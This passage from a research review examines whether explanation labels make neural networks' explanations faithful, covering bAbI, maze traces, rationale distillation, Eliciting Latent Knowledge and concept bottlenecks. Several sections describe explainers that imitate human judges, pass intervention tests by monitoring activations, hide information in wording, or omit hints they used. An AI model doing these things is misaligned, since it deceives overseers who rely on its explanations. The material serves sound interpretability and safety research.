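
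### Supporting sentences in bAbI

An early form of these labels only marked the relevant parts of the input. *Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (2015) introduced bAbI, a set of 20 artificial question-answering tasks, many about people who move around and carry things. The program that generates the stories also marks the *supporting facts*, the sentences needed to answer each question. For "Where is the football?", they could be "John is in the playground" and "John picked up the football".

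The first memory networks were trained on these marks as well as on the answers. They picked one sentence at each lookup and learned which one to pick from the marks, so the explanation label directly controlled what the answer was based on. *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) introduced a network trained without the marks, which Rosenbaum and colleagues later adapted for e-QRAQ. It spreads its weight over all the sentences, so training can use an error in the answer to adjust every lookup. The table gives the average error over the 20 tasks. An LSTM is a standard network for sequences.

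| Network | Trained with supporting facts | Error, 1,000 examples per task | Error, 10,000 examples per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory network | Yes | 6.7% | 3.2% |
| End-to-end memory network | No | 12.4% | 4.2% |
| LSTM | No | 51.3% | 36.4% |

The marks were most useful when data were scarce. On questions that need three supporting facts, the network trained with marks made no errors, while the end-to-end network got 21.9% wrong after 1,000 examples and 2.1% after 10,000. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the marks, because the two networks also differ in other ways. The end-to-end network that reached 4.2% was also a larger version.

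With enough answers to train on, the end-to-end network could often find the supporting facts itself. When asked where the milk was in one example, the network gave nearly all its weight to "John took the milk there" in the first two lookups and to "John moved to the hallway" in the third. The generator had marked these same two sentences as the supporting facts, but the network was trained without those marks.

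### Search traces for mazes

Supporting facts identify the relevant information but leave out the steps from it to the answer. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) used complete traces from A\*, a standard search algorithm, and tested whether their content matters. The task is to find a path through a maze on a 30 × 30 grid.

A\* keeps an open list of cells it could explore next. Each cell's total is g, the number of steps taken from the start, plus h, the distance to the goal ignoring walls. A\* repeatedly takes the cell with the lowest total off the list ("closes" it) and adds the free cells next to it ("creates" them). Suppose the start is (1, 3) and the goal is (2, 5). After closing the start, A\* might output "create 1 4 c1 c2", because (1, 4) is one step from the start and two from the goal, and "create 0 3 c1 c4" for the cell to the left. The totals are 3 and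 5, so it closes (1, 4) next. The search ends when A\* closes the goal, and the steps that led there give the path.

Valmeekam and colleagues trained language models with about 380 million parameters from scratch on 500,000 mazes, each with its trace and the correct path. A checker replayed every trace the models wrote. It rejected a trace if, for example, a step entered a wall or closed a cell not on the open list, or if the search led to a different path than the model gave. The researchers trained other models on the same mazes and correct paths but with *swapped* traces, each from a different maze. This control resembles the random image regions that Shrestha and colleagues used.

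Some models trained on mazes without loops, generated with Wilson's algorithm, and others on grids with randomly placed walls. The table shows the percentage of correct paths on five types of test maze and, in brackets, the percentage of those correct paths that came with a valid trace.

| Test mazes | Trained on Wilson, no traces | Trained on Wilson, correct traces | Trained on Wilson, swapped traces | Trained on random walls, correct traces | Trained on random walls, swapped traces |
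|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wilson | 10.0 | 79.9 (97.7) | 83.3 (0) | 40.8 (89.0) | 45.8 (0) |
| Kruskal | 6.9 | 83.2 (97.2) | 85.0 (0) | 44.6 (93.0) | 51.0 (0) |
| Depth-first | 0.0 | 54.0 (92.0) | 52.6 (0) | 19.9 (85.4) | 29.0 (0) |
| Cave | 0.1 | 0.0 | 11.7 (0) | 62.1 (85.2) | 95.4 (0) |
| Random walls | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.2 (0) | 56.2 (81.1) | 89.1 (0) |

On Wilson mazes, training on traces for the wrong maze raised accuracy from 10% to 83%, slightly more than training on correct traces did. On random-wall mazes, the model trained on traces for the wrong maze was much more accurate than the one trained on correct traces. Repeating the random-wall experiment with different starting weights, and with a different assignment of traces to mazes, gave similar results.

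The paper has no model trained on random walls without traces, so the random-wall result doesn't show whether swapped traces may have helped or correct traces may have done harm. Correct traces are thousands of tokens long (a token is a word or symbol), and any mistake in a trace will hurt a model that relies on it. About a third of the traces from the models trained on correct ones contained a malformed step, and many ran to the limit of 32,000 tokens without reaching a valid path. Such mistakes may matter less to a model trained on swapped traces, because its training doesn't reward relying on them.

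Valmeekam and colleagues also stress that a correct path can come with an invalid trace. This was rare for the model trained on Wilson mazes, which gave a correct path for 43.4% of the mazes across all five test sets and an error-free trace for 42.6%. It happened more often on harder problems. A model trained on 50,000 mazes with traces of 1,000 to 3,500 tokens found correct paths for 67.8% of new mazes of this kind, and 87.9% of those paths came with valid traces. On mazes that needed 4,000 to 4,500 tokens, it found correct paths for 16.2%, and about half of those came with valid traces.

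They then continued training with reinforcement learning that rewarded only the solution. The model trained on random-wall mazes with correct traces improved from 56.2% to 89.1% on that type of maze, but the share of its correct paths that had a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. Rewarding only the solution therefore does not ensure that a model will keep writing the kind of trace it was trained on.

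### Why traces for the wrong maze might help

A swapped trace doesn't contain the steps that solve the maze, so its benefit must come from something else, possibly extra computation. The model does a fixed amount of computation for each token, so writing a long trace lets it do much more computation before it starts writing the path. *State over Tokens* (2025) argues that reasoning tokens carry the state of a computation from one step to the next, and that readers should not assume the tokens' role matches their English meaning.

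The other possibility is that traces provide a better training signal. A trace for any maze contains information about which cells are neighbors and how distances change from one cell to the next. Learning to predict the trace could improve weights that the model also uses to write paths. The maze experiments don't separate the two explanations.

Valmeekam and colleagues got different results in an additional experiment, where they fine-tuned a pretrained model, Qwen3-8B, on 50,000 Wilson mazes with the A\* steps written out in English.

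| Traces in training | Wilson | Kruskal | Depth-first | Cave | Random walls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7 | 98.5 | 78.2 | 61.5 | 0.2 |
| Correct | 100.0 | 99.9 | 99.3 | 53.4 | 6.0 |
| Swapped | 98.0 | 98.2 | 76.6 | 38.1 | 0.7 |

The paper describes these results as largely consistent with the others, but correct traces outperformed swapped ones on every type of maze, and swapped traces underperformed no traces on four of the five. On depth-first mazes, the content of the traces accounts for the whole gain.

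### Question answering and arithmetic

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), from the same group, ran similar tests on question answering in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes*. They fine-tuned two small language models on three datasets, including bAbI. A rule-based program wrote short traces that gave the type of question and the relevant facts. For comparison, it also wrote traces with the wrong type and the wrong facts, still followed by the correct answer. Training on the incorrect traces did not consistently lower accuracy.

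In one test question, a man works for a university from 1965 to 1966, and the model has to find his other employer at the time. A Llama model trained on incorrect traces wrote that it needed a fact about a college where he had worked in 1959, then gave the correct answer, a museum. The trace would have misled anyone who took it for the model's reason, but the model had successfully learned the pattern in its labels, which was an irrelevant fact followed by a correct answer.

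In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) trained models with 124 million parameters on arithmetic word problems with up to 15 operations, generated by iGSM. Each problem gives some quantities directly and others in terms of each other, and the trace computes one quantity per sentence until it reaches the answer. A checker verifies that each step uses the right quantities and gets the right result. For some models, the researchers scrambled all the tokens in the first part of each training trace and left the rest intact.

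| Traces in training | Up to 15 operations | 15 | 20 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 83.3% | 58.0% |
| First 10% of sentences scrambled | 99.9% | 98.5% | 83.9% | 60.1% |
| First 30% scrambled | 98.6% | 74.9% | 43.5% | 27.8% |
| All sentences scrambled | 66.6% | 4.8% | 1.8% | 1.2% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 16.5% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 18.0% | 17.7% |

The model with swapped traces solved 82% of problems of familiar length, a result that Puduppully and colleagues emphasize. The model without traces solved 88%, so the swapped traces did not help. Most of the successes were on short problems. On problems with 20 operations, both models scored little more than the 15% that a model would get by always answering zero. Correct traces raised the score from 18% to 83%.

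Scrambling the first tenth of the sentences did no measurable harm, although none of the resulting traces passed the checker. The scrambled part still contained the names and values of the first few quantities, so the model may have found what it needed there.

No experiment has established why swapped traces helped so much with mazes and not with arithmetic. One difference is the length of the answer. A maze path has many steps, and the model can keep computing as it writes them. An arithmetic answer is a single number, so without a usable trace the model has to do the whole calculation before it writes the answer.

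As in the mazes, the traces became less reliable on harder problems, even for the model trained only on correct traces. On problems with 15 operations, 0.5% of its correct answers came with an invalid trace, and on problems with 23 operations, 31.6% did. About half of the invalid traces at 23 operations passed every check of the trace alone. Most of these used the wrong quantity in some step, an error that a reader can find only by comparing the trace with the problem.

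The labels also determined how selective the models' traces were. Models trained on traces that computed only the necessary quantities did the same in 99.9% of their own traces at 15 operations. For models trained on traces that computed every quantity in the problem, the figure was 40%. A short, well-directed trace is therefore weak evidence that the model planned its solution.

### Rationales from a larger model

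Few real tasks have a solver that can write traces, but a large language model can take the solver's place. This *teacher* receives a question, often with the correct answer, and writes a *rationale*, an argument in words for the answer. A smaller *student* model then trains on the rationales and answers. *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (2023) reports that a student trained on half of the available questions in ANLI, a dataset similar to e-SNLI, outperformed a language model 45 times its size. The student's training used no answers written by people.

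The student usually writes its rationale before its answer. Wadhwa, Amir and Wallace (2024), in *Investigating Mysteries of CoT-Augmented Distillation*, also trained students to write the answer first. The rationale then can't provide extra computation or content for the answer, so any gain must come from the training signal. The student can also skip the rationale after training. The table shows three students' accuracy on CommonsenseQA, a set of multiple-choice questions about everyday matters.

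| Training target | GPT-2 | Phi-1.5 | Gemma-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 63.1% | 67.8% | 68.5% |
| Rationale, then answer | 67.2% | 70.8% | 70.6% |
| Answer, then rationale | 70.9% | 72.6% | 72.6% |
| Shuffled rationale, then answer | 34.6% | 19.4% | 25.8% |
| Answer, then shuffled rationale | 69.6% | 72.2% | 71.1% |

Putting the rationale last gave the best results for every student, and also on the two other datasets. Shuffling the rationale's words made little difference in that position, but it made results much worse when the rationale came first.

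Part of that collapse must have come from students often failing to give a usable answer. On QuaRel, where each question has two options, students trained this way scored 33%, 45% and 21%, although guessing would give about 50%. Wadhwa and colleagues saw this failure in a related experiment. When they replaced most of the words in the rationales with a mask symbol, the students often wrote mask symbols until they reached the maximum length.

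They also tested whether extra computation alone helps by putting filler tokens before the answer. GPT-2 improved with up to about 11 of them, but never as much as with rationales, so the rationales contributed some information beyond the extra computation.

Much of that information was in a few words. When Wadhwa and colleagues kept only the words that an attribution method rated as most influential on the answer, GPT-2 reached 71.3%, and shuffling those words barely changed the result (71.2%). Words chosen with Word2Vec, an older method for measuring how similar words are, gave almost no gain (63.8%). Training on the influential words is close to training on an explanation vector, because the gain came from which words were chosen rather than from any argument they formed.

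Disorder does more harm in longer traces. Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, trained Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 4,618 math traces from another model, QwQ-32B-Preview. These traces include false starts, checks and corrections. The researchers damaged the traces in various ways and measured the student's average accuracy on four sets of math problems.

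| Training traces | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No training on traces | 56.7% |
| Correct traces | 66.3% |
| Traces that reach a wrong answer | 63.1% |
| 50% of digits replaced at random | 64.2% |
| 70% of digits replaced | 62.0% |
| All digits replaced | 2.7% |
| All sentences with words such as "wait" removed | 63.0% |
| All steps shuffled | 56.1% |
| All steps deleted, final solution kept | 49.5% |
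| Extra steps inserted throughout | 44.5% |

The paper concludes that the structure of a trace matters and the content of its steps has minimal impact. The claim about structure is right, since shuffling the steps removed the whole benefit, and deleting or inserting steps left the model worse than before training. The claim about content is too strong. Correct traces raised accuracy by only 9.6 percentage points, and the milder kinds of damage to the content removed between a fifth and almost half of this gain. Some of these differences may be noise, as one of the four sets has only 30 problems. A trace that reaches a wrong answer may also consist mostly of sound steps. Replacing all the digits presumably changed the final answers too, in which case the model was learning to answer with random numbers.

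### When the answer depends on the content

The clearest evidence that correct content matters comes from long calculations, which the arithmetic models could not solve without the right steps. *Chain-of-Thought Tokens are Computer Program Variables* (2025) attributes this to the intermediate results. Removing everything except numbers and symbols from the traces had little effect on accuracy. Using a single special token for each number also worked, and it gave better results than the original traces on multiplications of two five-digit numbers. A model can therefore depend on the values in a trace and hardly at all on the wording.

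In *Towards Efficient CoT Distillation* (2025), student models also improved as the share of accurate rationales in their training data rose, but the gains eventually leveled off. An experiment that compares two fairly accurate sets of rationales could therefore easily fail to detect the effect.

Changing a model's trace tests more directly whether its answer depends on the trace. The results vary with the model and its training. *SCOTT* (2023) replaced half the tokens in the rationales of a student model trained on human-written explanations. This changed the student's accuracy on CommonsenseQA by only 1.1%, so it largely ignored its own rationales. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) found a much stronger effect in Qwen3 models answering questions about several paragraphs of text. When the correct answer in a trace was replaced with a wrong one, the models copied the wrong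 answer in roughly 40 to 64% of cases. They depended mainly on the trace's conclusion. The last line alone helped nearly as much as the whole trace, and removing it lowered scores by 2.9 to 8.5 points.

*Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning* (2026) examined 601 traces that ended in a wrong answer and found that early errors typically propagated to the end. The sample leaves out every trace that reached the right answer, so we can't tell from it how often models recover from an error.

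*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 24 of 237 traces from language models contained an error but reached the correct answer. Only two of the 24 lacked a valid argument for that answer, and in some of the others the model had later repaired the error. Invalid arguments were far rarer here than on the hardest arithmetic problems, where 31.6% of traces were invalid, but the standards differ. The arithmetic checker rejects a trace for a single wrong step, while the human coders asked whether the argument as a whole still supported the answer.

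## Why a correct explanation need not be the model's reason

A checker can catch the error when a maze model finds the right path but writes an invalid trace. But a network can also produce a correct answer and a correct explanation independently of each other, and comparing them with the labels will not reveal this.

### The argument from equal losses

Most of the systems described so far learned from labels that a program or a person worked out from the task alone. The argument that such labels can't guarantee faithful explanations has three premises.

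1. The explanation label depends only on the task, so two networks that face the same story get the same label.
2. The loss compares a network's outputs with the labels and takes no account of how the network computed them.
3. Networks can compute the same outputs in different ways.

All networks that reproduce the labels have the same loss, whether or not their explanations describe how they reached their answers. If you think training is three times as likely to produce a faithful network as an unfaithful one, and both would match every label, a perfect explanation score shouldn't change your estimate. The explanations may well be faithful, but the score isn't evidence that they are.

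Labels that come from measuring the network itself are an exception, because they break the first premise.

### Two networks for one story

In a story from Rosenbaum and colleagues, Silvia and Maria both start in the porch, `$V0` goes from the porch to the boudoir, and the question is where Maria is. If every training story asked about a person and had exactly one variable, and that variable was always relevant, two quite different networks could match every label.

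The *list network* computes the possible answers and stores them as a list, which its explanation output copies. If the list contains one place, the network outputs that place. Otherwise, it outputs a request for the variable.

The *name network* chooses its moves without using the possible answers. If the story still contains a variable, the network asks the User about it. Once the User has replied, the network finds the last sentence with Maria's name and answers with the last place in that sentence. Another part of the network works out the list of possible answers and sends it only to the explanation output.

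Both networks output a question about who `$V0` is and a list containing the porch and the boudoir. When the User replies that `$V0` is Silvia, both answer "porch" and list only the porch. If the User had replied that `$V0` was Maria, both would have answered "boudoir". Their losses are equal at every step, but they behave differently when the stored list is edited.

| Edit to the stored list | List network | Name network |
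|---|---|---|
| Before the query, delete "boudoir" | Answers "porch" without asking | Still asks who `$V0` is |
| After the reply, replace "porch" with "boudoir" | Answers "boudoir" | Still answers "porch" |

The edit changes the explanation in both networks, but it changes the move only in the list network.

### Do shared layers settle the matter?

One reply is that a real network would rarely use separate computations to choose a move and explain it. In e-QRAQ, both depend on the same memory lookups. If the network has to compute the possible answers for its explanation anyway, reusing them may be the simplest way to choose a move. Lampinen and colleagues' results give this some support. Their agents that learned to explain choices by texture also came to choose by texture, even though only shared layers connected the explanations to the choices.

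The two outputs can use different information even though they share layers. The four lookups in the e-QRAQ network produce four vectors, which can hold both a list of places and Maria's last sentence, and each output can learn to use a different part. Training can also favor the shortcut, because finding a name takes less computation than tracking everyone a variable might stand for.

The order of learning matters too. With cross-entropy, the error signal for the correct move is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the network gives that move. If the network learns the shortcut first and p reaches 0.99, the signal is a hundredth of its maximum, so training does little to make the network base its moves on a list it learns later.

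In a diagram caption, Rosenbaum and colleagues say the explanations describe the network's "internal belief state". The labels can't establish this, because they describe what the simulator can infer from the story. An edit like the one in the table could test the claim, but the paper reports only how well the outputs match the labels.

Hind and colleagues claim less for TED, which "seeks to replicate the reasoning process of a human domain user" rather than probe the model's own. They recommend TED for people who use a model or are affected by its decisions, and methods that probe the model for people who build it. In support, they quote European data protection guidance that companies should find simple ways to explain the rationale for a decision or "the criteria relied on in reaching the decision". TED can supply a rationale, but it can't guarantee that the network relied on the criteria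 in that rationale.

### Imitating and reporting explainers

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, an AI safety nonprofit, describes the general form of the problem. Its example is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes the video so far and a plan of action, and predicts what the camera will show. People judge the predicted videos, and the system carries out the plan whose video looks best. Some plans might let a thief put up a screen showing the diamond and then take the real one. To predict the video correctly, the predictor must in some way represent the screen and the theft, but people watching the video see nothing wrong.

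Christiano and colleagues therefore consider adding another output, which shares the predictor's layers and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People supply the labels, using only plans simple enough for them to be sure of the answer. Training could produce either of two explainers:

- A *reporting explainer* finds where the predictor represents the diamond and translates this into words. Christiano and colleagues call it the direct translator.
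- An *imitating explainer* takes the predicted video and works out what a person would conclude from it. They call it the human simulator.

On the training set, people are always right, so both explainers give the same answers and have the same loss. When a screen fools people, the reporting explainer answers that the diamond is gone, and the imitating explainer answers that it is safe. If even one wrong label gets into the training set, the imitating explainer has the lower loss, because it copies the mistake.

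In the vault example, the predictor knows more than the labeler. In e-QRAQ, the labeler knows more, since the simulator is always right and the network is often wrong. Exact labels can favor imitation too.

| Situation | Label | Reporting explainer | Imitating explainer | Lower loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler and predictor both right | porch, boudoir | porch, boudoir | porch, boudoir | Equal |
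| Labeler wrong, predictor right | diamond safe | diamond gone | diamond safe | Imitating |
| Labeler right, predictor wrong | porch, boudoir | porch | porch, boudoir | Imitating |

In the last row, the network has wrongly ruled out the boudoir. If it reports its list accurately, the explanation omits an item that is in the label, which adds 1 to the squared error. Training can reduce this error by correcting the list that the network uses, which improves both the move and the explanation, or by teaching the network to compute the explanation separately, which leaves the mistake in place. The loss on the explanation is the same either way.

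### Proposed remedies and their counterexamples

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a "builder" proposes a training method and a "breaker" looks for a plausible case where it produces the wrong explainer. One such case is enough to reject the method, however unlikely the case is.

One way to improve the labels is to have someone operate the vault, invent tricks that would fool an observer, and label the results. An explainer that imitates an ordinary observer would then make mistakes in training. An explainer that imitates a very thorough observer, who checks for every trick a person could think of, would make no mistakes in training, but it would still fail if the system exploited a fact about transistors that no person knows. AI assistants could extend what people know, but finding and explaining everything the predictor has learned might take far more computation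 than training the predictor did. People could also adopt whatever model of the world makes the best predictions, but that model might have no concept of a diamond.

The other remedies penalize features that an imitating explainer would probably have. The last row comes from the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, which describes a contest that drew 197 proposals.

| Penalize an explainer for | Why this might favor reporting | Counterexample |
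|---|---|---|
| Complexity | Imitation needs a complete model of a person's understanding | The cost of imitation stays fixed, while the cost of translation grows with the predictor |
| Computation time | Reporting can reuse the predictor's work | Imitation may be quick if the training cases need only easy inferences |
| Using late stages of the predictor | Imitation needs the finished video | A thief fixes the camera first, so what people will believe is settled before the theft |
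| Working with many different predictors | Translation fits only one predictor | An imitator checks which predictor it has and gives nonsense answers for any other |
| Inconsistent answers across cases | An imitator considers each case separately | It may learn to pass the consistency checks |
| Abrupt changes in its answers | An imitator changes its answer as soon as the screen goes up too fast for the camera | The predictor's own representation may change abruptly, as when "not" enters a sentence |

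These counterexamples show what could go wrong but not how often it would. Christiano and colleagues are also optimistic about some remedies, particularly penalties on computation time. Christiano put the chance that a solution for the worst case exists at about 50%.

In the name network, reporting would not help even if a penalty favored it. The network's real reason is that the last sentence about Maria ends with "porch". The label vocabulary contains only places, so no explanation that matches the labels can express this reason.

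The more recent *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a language model on judgments from evaluators of varying quality, with each evaluator's quality included in the input. After training, the model is given the quality value for an ideal evaluator. The Alignment Research Center had already considered tagging labels with the quality of the judge. It objected that a model could learn how labels depend on the tag within the range seen in training, but behave badly when given a tag that no real judge could have earned. Only experiments can show whether models extrapolate as intended.

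### Experiments on eliciting knowledge

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight pretrained language models on each of 12 sets of questions with two possible answers. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic mistake when it contained "Bob". For addition, Bob accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high.

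The explainer was a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes one layer's activations as input. The researchers trained it on prompts with "Alice" and tested it on prompts with "Bob". The training labels matched both what is true and what the model will answer, but these differ on the "Bob" prompts.

Probes on middle layers mostly followed the truth. The best method closed 89% of the gap in AUC between a probe trained to follow Bob's answers and one trained to follow the truth. When the probes were trained only on easy questions and tested on hard ones, it closed 75% of the gap, for an AUC of about .79 (floor .53, ceiling .87).

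This result is encouraging for reporting explainers, because the trained probe tracked the truth even though another pattern fit the labels just as well. But a linear probe on a single layer has little capacity to imitate a person. An explainer with many layers of its own has much more, and a labeler's mistakes may be less regular than Bob's.

The result also shows that a model can represent information without using it to answer. When Bob is in the prompt, the probe correctly recovers what the model represents about the sum, but this would be a wrong explanation of the model's answer, which followed Bob's rule. The difference hardly matters in the vault, since the predictor has to use its information about the theft to predict the video. It matters a great deal for a refused loan, because a network may represent an applicant's salary accurately and still decide by postcode.

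Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) used no labels in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, so their method has no labeler to imitate. The method looks for a direction in the activations that gives a statement and its negation opposite truth values. Across six models and ten datasets, its answers were on average 4% more accurate than those the models gave when asked directly.

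Consistency alone doesn't identify the truth, however. Bob's opinions are also consistent, because he rejects the negation of any statement he accepts. When Mallen and colleagues trained this kind of probe on Alice's easy questions, it closed 54% of the gap on Bob's hard ones, but only 15% when they trained it on all the prompts, including Bob's.

Later work has tested models that write false statements. *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques* (Wang, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) compared several ways to make such models honest or to detect their lies. Fine-tuning on general examples of honesty worked best, along with prompts that encourage it. *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains an honest persona that reviews the model's own response. When the main model had a well-known political bias, the persona reliably pointed it out, but the researchers checked this by hand on a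 few scenarios. Detection seems to transfer less well. Anthropic cites a 2025 benchmark, *Liars' Bench*, in which detectors failed to generalize from some types of lie to others, and suggests that the detectors may have learned from lies the model would not have told by itself. Models trained to lie for an experiment may also be a poor guide to other models. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) proposes using censored models instead.

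All of these experiments test whether a model reports the information it has. Finding out why the model gave an answer takes a different kind of test.

### Testing what an answer depends on

Planting a hint is the simplest such test. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question, then ask it again with a hint that points to an option it didn't choose. If the model switches to that option, the hint probably caused the switch, and a faithful explanation should mention the hint. The score is the share of such switches for which the explanation mentions it.

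Some switches happen by chance. Suppose that, out of 100 four-option questions, the model switches to the hinted option 40 times and to each of the other two options 5 times. About 5 of the 40 switches would probably have happened without the hint. If 12 of the 40 explanations for these switches mention the hint, the score is 30%, or 34% if we count only the 35 switches that the hint seems to have caused.

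Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of test with six types of hint in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. On average, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of the cases where it had used one, and DeepSeek R1 did so in 39%. Both models date from early 2025, so current models may score differently. Even a model that mentioned every hint it used could still misdescribe the rest of its reasoning.

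*Counterfactual edits* apply the same idea to the content of an explanation. If a network refuses a loan because of "insufficient salary", researchers can raise the salary and run the network again. They can also change the postcode, which the explanation doesn't mention. When an explanation gives two grounds, such as salary and debt, fixing one may not change the decision even if the explanation is faithful, because the other is still enough for a refusal. The better test is to fix both, check that the network approves the loan, and then restore each problem on its own.

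An edit to the story can also reveal the name network's shortcut. In the original, Charles ends up alone on the terrace. If the edit has `$V0` leave from the terrace instead of the porch, `$V0` must be Charles, and Maria is still in the porch. The list network answers immediately. The name network asks who `$V0` is because the story still contains a variable, even though its explanation lists only one possible answer. This test doesn't require access to the network's activations, but it needs a case in which the shortcut and the explanation lead to different moves, and researchers who don't suspect the shortcut may never try one.

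Interventions on activations avoid that difficulty but require knowing where the network stores the relevant information. A probe can help find it but can't establish that the network uses it. When Mallen and colleagues trained probes on correct answers, the probes recovered those answers almost as well from prompts with Bob (AUC .862) as from prompts with Alice (.867), although the model's answers followed the truth only for Alice. The network might also keep two copies of the list, and editing the one that feeds only the explanation would make a faithful network look unfaithful.

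If training includes tests based on interventions, a network may learn to pass them. One prizewinning proposal in the Alignment Research Center's contest was to make the smallest change to the predictor that gets the explainer to change one answer, then have people check whether its other answers are plausible in the changed situation. An explainer could pass this test by monitoring one particular part of the activations. While that part is unaltered, the explainer gives the answers a person would give. If that part is altered, the explainer decodes the change as a description of a hypothetical situation and gives the answers a person would give about that situation. The smallest change that works is then to the monitored part, so the explainer passes without reporting anything the predictor used.

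The test of editing the stored list is harder to fake in this way, because the result depends on whether the network's move changes, not on how plausible its explanation is. It is also safer to run such a test only after training, so that the network is never rewarded for passing it.

### Making the prediction pass through the explanation

A designer can build in a connection between explanation and prediction instead of testing for one. An *explain-then-predict* system produces an explanation and then predicts from it. In concept bottleneck models such as JOEL, the explanation is a set of concept scores. The name network couldn't exist in a design like JOEL's, because it would have to compute its answer only from the explanation.

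The predictor in an explain-then-predict system often receives the original input along with the explanation, so it can ignore the explanation. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Interpretable Natural Language Understanding with Explanations as Latent Variables*, point out that earlier systems of this type therefore do not guarantee that their explanations reflect how the predictor decides.

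Their own system trains the explainer and the predictor together. It treats the explanation e as an unobserved step between a sentence x and its label y, and maximizes a lower bound on the probability of the correct label:

log p(y | x) ≥ E_q [ log p(y | e, x) + log p(e | x) − log q(e | x, y) ]

Here q is the explainer, and E_q is an average over the explanations it might write. The first term rewards explanations that help the predictor find the right label.

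This connects the two models during training, but they are much less connected when the system is used. For a new sentence, the predictor receives ten explanations from similar training sentences and chooses a label. The explainer then writes an explanation based on the sentence and that label, so the explanation a reader sees did not exist when the system made its prediction. Zhou and colleagues chose this order because explanations written without a label were often irrelevant or misleading.

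A strict bottleneck rules this out because the decision layer receives only the concept scores. But the scores can carry information that the concept names do not convey, a problem known as *leakage*.

Suppose a bank's past decisions refused all low-salary applicants except those from a favored postcode, who made up half the group. The concept "insufficient salary" is correct for the whole group. If the decision layer receives no other information about these applicants, it can do no better than give each a 50% chance of approval, which makes the cross-entropy 0.69. But suppose the concept layer outputs 0.51 for applicants from the favored postcode and 0.99 for the rest. Both scores exceed the threshold of 0.5, so everyone gets the explanation "insufficient salary". The decision layer receives the scores themselves, so it can approve applicants at 0.51 and refuse those at 0.99. The postcode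 then determines every decision, even though the decision layer uses only the score for "insufficient salary".

Joint training somewhat discourages leaking, because a score of 0.51 is a poor prediction when the concept is present. But if the total loss is L_decision + λ · L_concept, leaking still reduces it when λ is below a threshold. The table gives this threshold for three pairs of scores, assuming the decision layer gives the correct decision a probability of 95%.

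| Scores for the two groups | Average increase in concept loss | Leaking pays if λ is below | Weight needed in the decision layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 and 0.99 | 0.33 | 1.9 | 12.5 |
| 0.97 and 0.99 | 0.010 | 63 | 300 |
| 0.989 and 0.99 | 0.0005 | about 1,300 | 6,000 |

A higher λ shrinks the gap between the scores, but a larger weight in the decision layer can compensate. In practice, a penalty on large weights or limited numerical precision would restrict how small a gap could still affect the decision.

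Researchers can measure leakage by rounding the scores to 0 or 1 and running the decision layer again. In this example, accuracy on low-salary applicants would fall from 100% to 50%. A fall in accuracy doesn't always mean leakage, since a score of 0.51 may only reflect uncertainty about the salary. A more specific check is to compare applicants who have the same true concepts. If their scores still help predict the decision, the scores contain something besides the concepts.

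Rounding the scores during training closes this channel, but it also removes any legitimate uncertainty the scores express. A network with many concepts could still encode information in rare mistakes, for instance by wrongly adding "incomplete application" to the explanation for applicants from one postcode. These mistakes would at least lower its explanation score.

A model can encode information in the wording of an explanation without making the explanation less correct. For example, "insufficient salary" could stand for one postcode and "salary too low" for another. The Alignment Research Center raised the same objection to proposals to reward an explainer when its answers help another AI system with a task. The explainer could hide information for that system in its phrasing. Removing differences in wording would not be enough to prevent this, because the explainer could also encode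 information in its answers to questions that people can't check.

Another proposal in the contest was a bottleneck of this kind. The predictor would describe the situation in human terms, give the description to a system that reasons as a person would, and use the result in its own prediction. The hope was that the other system's result would be useful only if the description was honest. In the counterexample, the predictor describes a room with a computer that is running exactly the calculation the predictor needs, and says that everything that happens next depends on the computer's output. The other system would then do the calculation, and the prediction would depend on the explanation even though no such computer exists.

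## Labels taken from the model's own behavior

The argument from equal losses doesn't apply in the same way to labels that record what one network did. Two networks that give the same answers for different reasons can get different labels if removing part of the input affects them differently.

### Making one label

Suppose the right answer to a multiple-choice question is B, and the prompt contains "Hint: A". A program can turn this into a training example in five steps.

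1. Run the model on the whole prompt. It answers A.
2. Remove the hint, which is the *cue* under test, and run the model again. It answers B.
3. Add a question to the original prompt: if the hint were removed, how would the answer change?
4. Fill in a template to get the label, "The response would change to B."
5. Train the model to give this reply.

This takes two runs of the model and no human work. A model that ignores hints would answer B both times and get a different label.

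Imitation is still possible. The training examples might show that hints change this model's answers on hard legal questions but not on easy geography questions. An outside observer could learn this pattern from the same examples and then predict many of the labels without access to the model's computation.

### Labels from inside the network

Li and colleagues made labels like this one, and two other kinds about the network's interior. One kind describes *features*, which are directions in the model's activation space. If a feature is active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The labels for features were machine-written descriptions from Neuronpedia, a public catalog of features.

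The other kind comes from *activation patching*. While the model processes "Paris is the capital of", the researchers overwrite some of its activations with the corresponding ones from "Rome is the capital of". The explainer has to predict whether this changes the output and, if so, what the new output is.

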